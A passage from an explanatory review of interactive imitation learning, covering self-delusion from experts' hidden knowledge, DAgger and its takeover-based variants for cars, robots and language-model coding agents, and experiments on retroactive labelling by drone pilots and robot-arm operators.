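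An expert who tries to be fair to the learner may give the wrong answer. Knowing that the learner can't see the private source, the trader might say "wait until you know more", which may be good advice but isn't what the trader would do. The proof behind counterfactual teaching requires the action the expert would take with full knowledge. Averaging over many runs already makes the learner suitably uncertain, so an expert who hedges adds the same uncertainty a second time. The expert therefore needs instructions to use everything they know.

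An expert who relies on information the learner doesn't have also needs that information about the situations the learner reaches. For example, a doctor who noticed that their own patient looked frightened can't say what they would do for the learner's patient without seeing that patient too. If nobody can identify what the expert noticed, the developer can't include it in a written description and may need the expert to be there in person.

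It is unclear how well people can do any of this. Ortega and colleagues support the method with a proof that treats the expert as a fixed rule that chooses an action from the hidden fact and the history. Vuorio and colleagues found that DAgger, used with a learner that has memory, solved the problem in three simulated control tasks, but their experts were trained programs rather than people.

### Guessing, and acting on the guess

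Even with perfect answers, counterfactual teaching doesn't teach the learner how to look for the hidden fact. It learns to choose each action with probability

P(a) = Σ P(a | θ) · P(θ),

where P(θ) is its current belief in each possible hidden fact, and the sum runs over all of them. Drawing an action from this formula is the same as first drawing a guess about the hidden fact and then doing what an expert who believed that guess would do. This procedure is called *Thompson sampling*. After one failed pull of arm 3, for example, the bandit learner acts as if arm 3 were best 8% of the time, and as if one of the others were best 92% of the time.

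Thompson sampling works well on the bandit because pulling an arm also tests it, and a wrong pull loses little reward. It can work badly when there is a better way to find out which option is best. Suppose the player gains 1 point for opening the box with the prize, loses 1 for opening the box with the frog, and can look inside a box first by giving up 0.1. Looking first earns 0.9 on average, while opening a box at random earns 0 on average. But an expert who knows where the prize is never needs to look and always answers "open this box", so the learner never learns to look, however many answers it gets.

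The same thing could happen in medicine. A doctor who already knows the diagnosis treats the patient without ordering tests, and a learner trained on that doctor's answers would guess a diagnosis and treat the patient for it. Ordering a test would be much better, especially if the wrong treatment does lasting damage. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that interventional imitation may not find the hidden fact as quickly as possible, and that finding it that quickly may require active exploration.

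One way to get demonstrations of searching is to withhold the hidden fact from the expert as well. A doctor who sees only the learner's information will order the test. The expert then has no hidden information that could cause self-delusion in the learner, though the learner may still need help with unfamiliar states.

### When the problem is small

Ortega and colleagues accept that self-delusion makes little difference in many domains. False evidence from the learner's own actions hardly matters if its observations soon reveal the hidden fact. Suppose the best arm in the bandit pays out 99% of the time and the others 1%. After one unrewarded pull, the learner's belief that it pulled the best arm falls to 1.5% if it conditions on its action and 0.3% if it treats the action as an intervention. Either way, it will try another arm.

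The reverse case is more worrying, because a more reliable expert makes the delusion worse. Each action is then stronger evidence of what the expert knew. With the original payouts, suppose the expert picks the best arm 96% of the time and each other arm 1% of the time. One unrewarded pull raises the conditioning learner's belief that the arm is best from 20% to 89%. Vuorio and colleagues expect the largest delusions when the expert is consistent and the environment is noisy, or when the hidden fact always affects the expert but only sometimes affects what happens.

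For language models, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the text reveals what the writer knew or intended, and large when it is ambiguous. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often real text is ambiguous. If the hidden fact can be recorded, the simplest remedy is to show it to the learner during both training and use.

### Training on the learner's own runs

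Douglas and colleagues argue that a model can lose its delusions without an expert if it trains on the results of its own actions. They tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten switches had the same correct settings in every game, while the last five changed at random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so the lock always opened once they finished. A small model trained on their games therefore predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses at the last five switches.

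Douglas and colleagues then let the model play, marked each game in which it had not found the code as a failure, and trained it further on those games. They measured delusion as the gap between the model's predicted chance that the lock would open and the true chance. Delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, mostly because the model gave success a lower chance. The share of games in which it found the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

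The padlock model needed the outcome labels to improve, because they came from outside the model and marked which guesses had failed. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text goes back into its training data as if it were ordinary text, retraining only confirms the model's delusions. In many tasks that developers would want a model to learn by imitation, only the expert can judge success, so the expert is still needed.

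Douglas and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining leads to the best possible policy under certain conditions, including a task of fixed length, a finite number of states and actions, and a starting policy that gives every action some chance. The retraining uses only runs that earned the reward, so the proof guarantees success at the task, but the resulting policy may not act like the expert. They suggest that self-delusion could explain why a language model that guesses the wrong author for a paper then defends the guess, but they leave tests on full-scale language models to future work.

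### Learning without an interactive expert

Vuorio and colleagues show that demonstrations alone can be enough if the hidden fact stays the same throughout each run and every run is long enough to try everything. In the bandit, a very long demonstration shows both how often each arm pays out and which arm the expert prefers. The learner can then weight each demonstration by how well its payouts match those in the learner's own run, ignoring how well the choices match, and copy the experts in the demonstrations that fit best.

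The proof assumes infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, in which every action occurs infinitely often in every state. Few real demonstrations come close, so the practical version lets the learner explore the environment:

1. The learner acts in the environment, and a second network learns to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds.
2. That network estimates the hidden fact in each of the expert's recorded runs.
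3. The learner clones the expert's actions, with the estimate as an extra input.

The learner explores without knowing the hidden fact, so the second network can't use the learner's actions as clues to that fact. The method reached the ideal interventional result on the bandit. Vuorio and colleagues also tried it on three simulated control tasks, including a moon lander in which two engine controls might be swapped. It matched DAgger on two and came close on the third, where an ant-like robot had to find a goal and could set off in the wrong direction. DAgger probably did better there because the expert's answers showed the robot how to recover after going the wrong way.

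With this method, the learner spends time in the environment instead of asking the expert questions. That is easy in a simulator but may be expensive or dangerous elsewhere. Vuorio and colleagues used unlimited expert data and did not try to keep the number of training runs low. They also note that a fixed hidden fact is a poor match for driving, where road conditions change along the way.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses only recordings and allows the hidden information to change during a run. It separates what the expert knows from disturbances that nobody sees. In its example, airline staff set profit margins using their knowledge of seasonal demand, which the data don't include. Fluctuating operating costs then change the final price without the staff knowing. Part of each recorded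 price is therefore a disturbance that the learner shouldn't copy.

The main assumptions of Shao and colleagues' method are that the disturbance is simply added to the expert's action and that disturbances at least k steps apart are independent. Events from more than k steps ago are then unrelated to the current disturbance but still help to predict the current situation, so the method uses them to separate what the expert intended from the disturbance. With 40 recorded runs of 500 steps, it beat the other methods they tried on the pricing task and on three simulated robots. Its advantage shrank as k grew, and at k = 20 on the pricing task, it did about as well as a method that ignored the expert's private knowledge.

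This is a weaker answer to self-delusion than it may seem, because it removes the disturbance but not the false evidence in the learner's actions. The method estimates the expert's average action given the recorded history, which includes the expert's own past actions. The error bound assumes that this history nearly reveals what the expert knows. It includes a term of 2δT² for a run of T steps, where δ measures how far the history falls short of revealing it. When each step can earn at most 1, the bound is uninformative unless δ is below 1/(2T), or 0.001 for a 500-step run. Shao and colleagues also say that the value of k generally can't be checked from data, and that their method doesn't suit areas such as healthcare, where disturbances often don't simply add to the action.

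### Tests on language models

The closest thing to a large test of counterfactual teaching comes from *on-policy self-distillation*, a way of training language models to solve maths problems. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the method. A model, called the student, writes an attempt at a problem. A second copy of the model, called the teacher, is given the same problem and a reference solution. At each point in the student's attempt, the teacher gives a probability to every possible next token, and the student trains to match those probabilities. The teacher is an expert with hidden information, and it evaluates what could come next in an attempt the student wrote, without writing the next token itself.

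Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, tested how well the teacher recovers from the student's mistakes. They cut failed attempts short and had both copies of the model, teacher and student, continue from the same point. With a student of 1.7 billion parameters, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. On attempts that had ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%. An informed model can therefore often recover from a history of mistakes, and its knowledge helps most when there are mistakes to fix.

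But the student isn't given the solution. Hossain and colleagues prove that it can at best learn the average of the teacher's answers over all the solutions the teacher might have been shown, just as the bandit learner averages over arms. When the teacher's answer depends heavily on the solution, training cannot remove all of the loss and may leave the student less certain. The method's average gain on three maths competitions was 3.05 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only 0.14 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

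A correct label can be of little use to a learner that can't tell when it applies. Hossain and colleagues did better by training mainly on attempts that had reached the right answer and showing the teacher another of the student's own attempts instead of the reference solution. This gained 3.2 to 3.8 points at every size. The method also drops most of the failed attempts, which are where DAgger would query the teacher.

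Other results suggest that the teacher's hidden knowledge explains only part of the benefit:

- *Which token to choose after a mistake.* *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared next steps picked by the student with next steps picked by a copy that could see the solution, starting from about 150 points where the student had gone wrong. The informed choice raised later success by 5.7 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The differences for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were +0.7 and −1.2, and neither was reliable.
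- *Irrelevant information.* In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), showing the teacher a solution to an unrelated problem trained better students than showing it the correct answer on its own.
- *Information in the student's own style.* *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026) found that students scored 27.5 when the teacher saw a correct attempt by the student, 20.8 when it saw the reference solution, and 19.0 when it saw only the answer.

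Benchmark scores for small models are noisy. Robert and Qader point out that one common maths competition has only 30 questions, so each question is worth more than three points. They also report that follow-up studies found losses of up to 17% after applying this training to models that already reason at length.

Maths problems also differ from the prize and the frog because a student that reasons well enough can work out the answer from the problem itself. No amount of reasoning will reveal which box holds the prize. The shrinking gains in larger models fit this, since a stronger student needs the reference solution less. A customer's unstated reason for calling is more like the prize, because the only way to learn it is to ask.

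## Putting the expert into the situation

To put an expert in a state that the learner reaches, the developer has to recreate the state or wait for the learner to reach it. The expert also needs enough time to understand the situation.

### Restoring a saved state

In a simulator, the developer can save the full state when the learner gets into trouble and load it later with an expert at the controls. The expert can study the scene before the simulation resumes. Several experts can start from the same moment, or one expert can try several moves from it, without a crash causing any real damage.

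Something similar is possible in coding tasks. The developer copies the project's files as the learner left them, along with a record of its commands and their output, and the expert continues from there. But the copy doesn't include the outside world. If the learner has already emailed a customer, restoring the files won't unsend the email.

Physical robots are harder to return to an earlier state. Gao and colleagues note that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. People often have to reset the scene before the next attempt.

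In their HG-DAgger tests on a real car, Kelly and colleagues compromised by simulating the parked cars it had to weave between. An expert who could see the simulated cars drove with a second steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver monitored the vehicle. The expert could thus control a real car without damaging anything if they hit a simulated one. This works for obstacles but not for dangers that come from the car itself, such as a skid.

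### When the human decides to take over

In a takeover, the expert watches the learner reach the state, so nobody has to restore it. HG-DAgger lets the expert choose when to take the wheel and when to give it back.

Kelly and colleagues want the driver to control the car for long stretches because people steer by feedback, constantly adjusting to how the car responds. When DAgger picks at random who controls the car at each step, only some of the driver's commands take effect. The steering seems to lag, and the driver may overcorrect. If the learner has control throughout, the driver gets no feedback on their own steering.

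They compared the methods by starting from a policy cloned on 10,000 steps of human driving and adding about 2,000 expert labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger, whose results became unstable in later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the labels got worse as the driver lost control of the car, but they did not test this separately. The trained policies then drove the test car past five arrangements of obstacles:

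| Training method | Collisions | Times the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The reported rates imply that the cloning and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre, so the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger is just two incidents. A more robust result is that the distribution of HG-DAgger's steering angles was 21% closer to the human's than DAgger's was, by a standard distance measure.

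Takeovers also show when the human lost confidence in the learner. The learner in this experiment was a group of neural networks, and Kelly and colleagues used the disagreement between them as a measure of doubt. They averaged the doubt at the most recent takeovers to get a warning threshold. In simulation, the learner crashed about 12 times as often per metre when it started above the threshold as when it started below it. After training, a developer could use the threshold to decide when a more cautious controller should take control.

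### What it means when the expert does nothing

HG-DAgger ignores the stretches where the expert let the learner drive. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, use those stretches too. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that the expert leaves the learner alone while its driving is good enough and takes over as soon as it is not. Each run then provides three kinds of training data:

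- The learner's actions well before a takeover count as good enough.
- Its last actions before the takeover count as bad.
- The expert's actions during the takeover are examples to copy.

The learner gives each action a in state s a score Q(s, a) and picks the action with the lowest score. Training pushes the scores of good-enough actions below a fixed threshold B and the scores of bad ones above it. During a takeover, it also pushes the score of the expert's action below that of every alternative.

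The developer has to choose how many steps before the takeover to mark as bad. Spencer and colleagues used a one-tenth-scale car that planned 15 steps ahead, or about three metres. They marked the last 15 steps as bad, reasoning that when the car ended up in a bad state, it had usually been planning to go there for that long. This also covered the expert's reaction time, which was shorter.

They tested Expert Intervention Learning on a sharp right turn. It took 311 steps of expert driving before the car reliably avoided collisions, while training on recoveries alone, as in HG-DAgger, took 223. But the car trained only on recoveries weaved, scoring 0.0217 on a measure of jerky steering, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human. Most of that car's training data showed someone swerving away from a wall, with very little ordinary driving.

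Part of this problem may come from the set-up. The small car started with a single full demonstration, whereas Kelly and colleagues started with 10,000 steps of ordinary driving. Keeping plenty of demonstrations in the training data should reduce the weaving. Even so, recoveries only show the learner how to get out of trouble. Spencer and colleagues prove that a learner can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them.

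An expert's inaction is also weaker evidence than an action. It suggests that the learner's choice was acceptable, but the expert might have done something quite different. A learner trained on this evidence may become safe without becoming much like the expert. The inference fails if the expert was distracted or didn't see the problem coming. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that supervision still requires alertness, and they leave studying how tiring it is to future work.

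In their simulations, it also mattered how readily the expert stepped in. An expert who stepped in at the slightest fault kept the learner away from the varied states it needed to learn from, and one who almost never stepped in provided too few corrections. The best results came from an expert between these extremes.

### When the robot asks for help

A human who decides when to take over has to watch all the time, which makes it difficult to supervise several robots. The alternative is for the robot to request a takeover. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, describe a robot that does this in two kinds of state:

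- *Novel states.* The developer trains several policies on different samples of the expert's data. When they disagree strongly about what to do, the state is probably unlike anything in the data.
- *Risky states.* Another network estimates the robot's chance of finishing the task from its current state. A low chance triggers a request even if the state is familiar, as when a ring jams against the peg it should slide over.

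The developer sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of steps, and the method calculates both thresholds from the states the robot has already visited. The human keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the human's and its estimated risk is below the median. This makes takeovers longer but less frequent.

Long takeovers make sense because each switch takes time. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the human as C × (L + I), where C is the number of takeovers, L is the time lost in switching, and I is the average number of actions per takeover. They tested several methods with ten people. With SafeDAgger, an older method, people made 22.1 takeovers and 234 actions on average, while with ThriftyDAgger they made 7.9 takeovers and 179 actions. The burdens are 234 and 179 if switching takes no time, and 455 and 258 if each switch takes as long as ten actions.

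The ten participants supervised three simulated robots, each trying to put rings on a peg. They played a memory card game until a robot asked for help, except with HG-DAgger, where they watched all three robots instead. ThriftyDAgger led to 9.2 successful placements per session, compared with 5.1 for HG-DAgger. With ThriftyDAgger, participants also found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 20.9 for the next best method that lets the robot ask for help.

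This is good evidence that people can help robots after being interrupted. It is weaker evidence about tasks where the situation keeps changing, as it does in a moving car. A robot that had asked for help stood still until someone was free, so the participant found it in the same state that had triggered the request.

In a separate training experiment with one robot, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded on its own in 73 of 100 attempts, and the HG-DAgger policy in 57. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the robot's requests for help were as informative as takeovers chosen by an expert. But the human performed about 44 actions per successful training run with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger, so the extra data may explain some of the difference.

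#### Predicting when the expert would step in

Novelty can be a poor guide to when a robot needs help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows a simulated drive in which the car in front turns suddenly. The expert would have taken over, but the networks' disagreement, which served as the measure of novelty, was too low to trigger a request. On a later curve, their disagreement triggered a request even though the learner was driving well.

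The AIM method trains a network to predict whether the expert would step in. In states where the expert has acted, the network learns a score of −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the learner's action if the two differ by more than a set amount. AIM also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so the learner can ask the expert for help before it reaches a dangerous moment. As the learner matches the expert more closely, the scores fall and it asks less often. The expert has to watch continuously only during the first two runs.

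Each method had 2,000 steps of the expert's attention in a driving simulator. The learner trained with AIM then completed 82% of test drives, close to the expert's 84%, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger. For HG-DAgger, the 2,000 steps included time the expert spent watching, so its learner got only about 900 expert actions, against about 1,900 for AIM. The comparison is fair if watching is as much work for the expert as driving.

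However, the experts in these tests were neural networks, which respond instantly and never lose concentration. Cai and colleagues list the lack of human experiments as a limitation. Their results support AIM's choice of when to ask, but don't show how well a person would drive after being summoned. All these methods can also miss a dangerous mistake if the learner's own estimate gives no sign of a problem.

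### States that never reach the expert

A careful supervisor takes over before the situation becomes dangerous. Kelly and colleagues note that experts therefore tend to steer data collection away from risky states. Suppose the pilot in the forest always takes control when the drone is three metres from a trunk. The data will then include examples of turning away at three metres, but no labels for states one metre from the trunk.

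This gap does little harm while a pilot is supervising, since the pilot will take over at three metres again. If the drone later flies alone and misses that turn, it enters states it wasn't trained on. The more dangerous a state is, the earlier people will act to prevent it, so there is the least data on the states where a mistake would do the most damage. Marking the steps before a takeover as bad can teach the learner to avoid these states, but not what to do if it reaches one.

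Waiting longer before taking over would produce labels for some of these states, but the expert would have less time to react. If the response is clumsy, the learner is still trained to copy it. Spencer and colleagues let the developer mark the states at the start of a takeover as bad, but the learner still copies the expert's actions there. In some states, a crash is already unavoidable, and even the best answer can only limit the damage.

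A sufficiently accurate simulator can cover states in which it would be too dangerous to hand control to the expert. Without one, the developer can show the expert a recording and ask what the learner should have done. Hoque and colleagues warn that this is difficult when the state is far from anything the expert would normally encounter, because the expert may have to interact with it to work out the correct behaviour.

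### What it costs to arrive in the middle

An expert who takes over has missed some or all of the lead-up. Researchers have measured the effects in partly automated cars, whose drivers have to resume control when the automation reaches its limits.

Drivers can take over from an automated car quickly. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of a little under three seconds. Times vary much more when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) found that drivers in a simulator took from about 2 to 26 seconds.

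Drivers need more time to understand the traffic around them than to take hold of the wheel. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people clips of traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the final scene. Their memory for the number and positions of the cars stopped improving once the clips reached about 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

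Steering takes longer still to settle. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position on the road after automation switched off. A five-second takeover would therefore end before the driver's steering had settled.

Time pressure also affects the decision itself. In *"Take Over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those given five seconds decided sooner but generally responded worse.

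These figures don't transfer directly to training a robot. Many of the drivers had been doing something else before they took over. An HG-DAgger supervisor watches the road throughout and should need less time, but an expert who answers a robot's request is more like those drivers. Discarding the first few seconds of each takeover would remove the shakiest actions, but those seconds often contain the recovery the developer wanted. In a simulator, the developer can replay the previous 20 seconds or so before giving the expert control.

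#### Chess players and random boards

Studies of chess suggest that experts may also find it harder to take in a situation that competent play would not produce. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed players a position for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. For positions from the middle of real games, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and both placed only a few correctly.

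Chase and Simon's explanation was that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remember each group as a unit. Random boards contain few such groups. *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) later reviewed more experiments and found that strong players keep an advantage on random boards, though a much smaller one than on real positions. Even a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and stronger players know more patterns.

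A learner that imitates an expert usually produces situations between these extremes. Most of its actions resemble the expert's, so most of the situation looks familiar, but one or two strange moves may have left an important piece in an odd place. The chess results suggest that an expert will need longer to take in such a position than a position from normal play, and may overlook the odd piece if rushed.

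The results don't show that an expert placed in a situation would choose badly. Remembering a board is a different task from finding a good move on it, and strong players regularly solve chess problems from positions they had no part in creating. With enough time to study the situation, the expert may choose very well. The driving studies come closer to measuring decisions, but they compare drivers with each other or with ordinary manual driving, not with what the same driver would have done after getting into that exact situation unaided.

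A developer can place experts in states from their own earlier runs to estimate how much missing the lead-up affects what they do. If an expert acts differently from before, some of the difference comes from missing the lead-up and some from ordinary inconsistency. Repeating the test with and without a replay of the lead-up would help to separate the two.

### When the expert is a model

Putting the expert into the situation takes much less time and effort when the expert is a language model. The model can read a long record of someone else's work in seconds, and the developer can place it in thousands of states without tiring it.

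Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, apply this to software agents, which fix bugs by reading files, running commands and editing code over many turns. Their method works like this:

1. The student model starts on a bug.
2. At a random turn, usually within the first 30, the expert model takes over and works until the end.
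3. The developer runs the project's tests and discards the attempt if any test fails.
4. The student trains only on the expert's part of the remaining attempts.

The expert gets the full history, reformatted to look like its own, with no indication that another model wrote it. In one example, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and then the expert found it, fixed it and tested the fix. With a 32-billion-parameter student, 62% of the mixed attempts solved the problem, compared with 36% when the student worked alone.

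In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer explains why the method switches only once. A language model stores intermediate results as it reads, so it can continue its own work with little extra computation. Switching to another model means processing the history again from the start, which a simple version of DAgger would require at every turn. Letting the expert finish also allows the developer to test the result, which a single corrected action doesn't.

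Relative to the score from ordinary imitation, the gains were 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger student solved 39.0% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified when trained on the mixture of takeovers and full demonstrations, and 34.4%, or 23 fewer, when trained on a similar number of full demonstrations alone.

That difference is not much larger than the variation between evaluations. When Lauffer and colleagues re-ran a competing 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 36.4%, below the 40.2% its developers had reported. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, also rates the benchmark as flawed. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Faulty tests affect both training methods, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score.

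Data quality mattered about as much as the takeovers. Some students got stuck repeating a command or reading file after file, and some of these attempts still passed the tests. Without a filter for such loops, the larger student's final score fell from 40.0% to 36.4%. When it also trained on its own part of each attempt, the score fell to 31.8%, close to the 31.2% it had before this training.

#### Asking at every turn

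In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) query the expert model at every turn. In the main version, as in DAgger, the system picks at random whether the expert or the student acts at each turn, and it picks the expert less often as training goes on. In a second version, the student acts first and the expert then takes over for the rest of the attempt.

They tested both versions on the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that worked in their set-up:

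| Training method | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, expert scores its tokens | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student first, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Control chosen at random each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Random switching worked best here, although Kelly and colleagues avoided it because it degrades human driving. Steering lag doesn't affect a language model, which produces the next action from the history in the same way whether or not the system will carry that action out. At a single turn, putting such an expert into the situation is therefore almost the same as asking it a hypothetical question, whereas for a person the two can be very different.

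Li and colleagues suggest that the expert's turns help most early on, when a weak student working alone soon reaches states from which little useful work is possible. After about 3,000 training examples, the smaller student solved 20% of a 100-problem subset when the data had been collected with random switching, compared with 13% when it had collected the data alone.

These gains show that training on an expert's actions in states the learner reached can help a language model, but they don't show that putting a human expert into those states works. A programmer who takes over at turn 30 has to read the earlier commands, work out which conclusions to trust, and decide whether to continue or start again. Neither study measures how long this takes or how often people get it wrong, and Lauffer and colleagues mention human experts only as a possible extension. They also kept only the takeovers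 that passed the tests, which developers can't do in tasks where the expert is the only judge of success.

### A robot trained on human takeovers

More direct evidence comes from robots. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2025) describes a system called HIL-SERL. A person watches a robot arm attempt a task, such as fitting a memory module into a circuit board, and takes over with a hand controller when the arm gets stuck. The robot learns from these corrections and from its own attempts, with a reward for completing the task.

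On most tasks, the robots succeeded on nearly every attempt after one to two and a half hours of training. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. People can therefore give useful help partway through a task.

But the reward also contributed, by letting the robot improve on the human's corrections and drop the ones that didn't help. A correction could therefore be slow or clumsy and still be useful. A learner that only imitates will copy a clumsy correction along with the good ones.

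## Asking for the right action after the fact

Retroactive labels and other hypothetical answers let a developer collect corrections without giving anyone control of the system. Researchers tested this with people in two experiments, one with a drone in 2012 and one with a robot arm in 2016. The drone learned to avoid trees, but the arm performed worse than when it learned from ordinary demonstrations.

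### The drone pilot

After the first round of training, the learner flew the drone while Ross and colleagues recorded the pilot's joystick commands. The pilot could easily see whether the drone should go left or right, but it was harder to judge how sharply it should turn without seeing it respond. The pilot often turned too far, and Ross and colleagues warn that performance can drop quickly once a learner copies such turns. They added a vertical line to the pilot's camera image. The line slid left or right with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would go if it obeyed. They report that the pilot's commands improved, but give no measurements.

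The pilot also reacted late. A pilot in control knows which way the drone is about to turn, but one who is only labelling has to see the learner's turn first, so the dataset pairs the right command with the wrong image. At 1.5 metres per second, the drone's speed in dense forest, a half-second delay would attach each command to an image taken 75 cm too far along the path. Ross and colleagues therefore let the pilot label a recording played at a third of normal speed, where the same delay covers only 25 cm of flight. With a faster drone, the replay would have to be slower to keep the error that small.

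The pilot could still take over or force an emergency landing to prevent crashes. This kept the most dangerous states out of the dataset, as takeovers do in HG-DAgger. Ross and colleagues note that DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the region the pilot considers safe.

Indoors, the drone flew at 0.35 metres per second past artificial trees, in eleven fixed layouts with at most two obstacles each. The pilot still had to step in after the first and second rounds of training. After the third, the drone got through all eleven layouts without help, though it had also trained on them. Outdoors, three rounds of training gave these results:

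| | Sparse park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | about 1 per 12 × 12 m | about 1 per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Average distance per failure | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| Same, leaving out branches, leaves and trees outside the camera's view | about 120 m | about 120 m |
| Pilot's own flying | over 220 m, no trees hit | about 80 m per failure |

Better labels would not have prevented many of these failures. In the park, 29% of failures happened because the camera's narrow view hid an obstacle, and 32% involved things like branches and leaves, which the pilot also had trouble seeing.

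Ross and colleagues' result shows that a learner can make good use of a pilot's unexecuted commands. But each round added more data as well as a different kind of data, and they did not train a second drone on the same amount of ordinary piloting for comparison. More demonstrations might have worked just as well.

### The robot arm

Laskey and colleagues made that comparison in 2016 with a different task. A robot arm that could rotate and extend had to push apart four clustered objects on a table until the centre of one was at least 10 cm from the centres of the others. Ten students who knew robotics, but not these training methods, taught the arm in two ways.

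Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 of the learner's own runs, in an order that varied between students. To label a run, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to enter the movement the arm should have made. An overlay showed how large that movement was. The developers then trained one neural network on all 60 demonstrations and another on the first 20 demonstrations plus the 40 labelled runs, and tested each from 30 new starting positions.

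The networks trained on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on retroactive labels succeeded about 40%. The labelling set-up already included a slowed recording and a display of the command, which are versions of the two fixes used with the drone, so those fixes are not always enough.

This was a pilot study with only ten participants, and the size of the gap could easily be different in a larger group. The success rates also don't show whether the learner's runs contained harder states or the students labelled those states badly.

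#### Evidence for harder states

The students' demonstrations stayed close to a few useful paths. The learner wandered much more widely, into places where the arm had to back up or quickly change direction, so the same number of runs gave its network more to learn from.

Laskey and colleagues checked how well each network predicted the actions in ten runs kept out of its training data. The average error in extending the arm was 2.1 mm with demonstrations and 3.4 mm with retroactive labels. For rotation, it was 0.009 and 0.014 radians, respectively. Laskey and colleagues suggest that corrections are more complex and therefore harder to learn, but inconsistent labels would also be harder to predict. The difference in extension error is also not very certain, because the standard error on the 3.4 mm figure is 1.0 mm and the gap between the two methods is only 1.3 mm.

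#### Evidence for worse labels

Five of the students came back for a more direct test. Each gave five demonstrations with the game controller, then tried to enter the same movements through the labelling interface. The correlation between the demonstrated and labelled movements was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for translation (extending the arm). Squaring these correlations shows that the labels could predict 36% of the variation in the students' actions for rotation and 5% for translation.

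Harder states can't explain this mismatch, because the students had reached these states themselves. The interface may explain part of it, since a mouse works differently from a game controller, and someone who knows what they would do may still enter it badly.

Correlation is also an imperfect measure of these errors. Someone who made every turn twice as large as it should be would score a perfect 1, so the test could miss the drone pilot's habit of turning too far. If someone extended the arm at an almost constant speed, small errors could produce a very low correlation. Laskey and colleagues didn't train a robot on the matched labels, so it is unclear how much of the 20-point gap these errors explain.

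### When the answers are perfect

Using a program as the expert removes human error, so any remaining problem must come from the states or the learner. Laskey and colleagues ran such tests on 100 random grid worlds, in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal square and avoid penalty squares. The robot slipped to a wrong neighbouring square 16% of the time.

In the grid worlds, DAgger did better than demonstrations with a simple linear learner, though neither matched the expert. With large decision trees, which could represent the expert's policy, both methods matched the expert and needed about the same amount of data. A flexible learner may therefore gain little from having an expert label the states it reaches. That could explain why DAgger lost its advantage, but not why it fell 20 points behind demonstrations on the robot arm, so something else must have hurt its performance there.

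Random labelling errors are probably not the cause. When the expert's labels were random 30% of the time, both methods needed more data but still reached the expert's level at a similar rate. The right action was still the most common label, so the errors averaged out. Consistent errors, such as turning too far or answering late, don't average out, because more labels only teach the learner to repeat them more reliably.

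#### A learner that gets stuck

Laskey and colleagues also prove that even perfect answers can lead to a worse policy. In their example, the learner must choose left or right three times in a row, but it is so simple that it can only go "always left" or "always right".

The expert goes left at the first choice, but a quarter of the time the move slips and the run ends up on the right. After that, the expert keeps going left on the left side and right on the right side. "Always left" is the better policy. It disagrees with the expert 0.5 times per run on average, compared with once for "always right".

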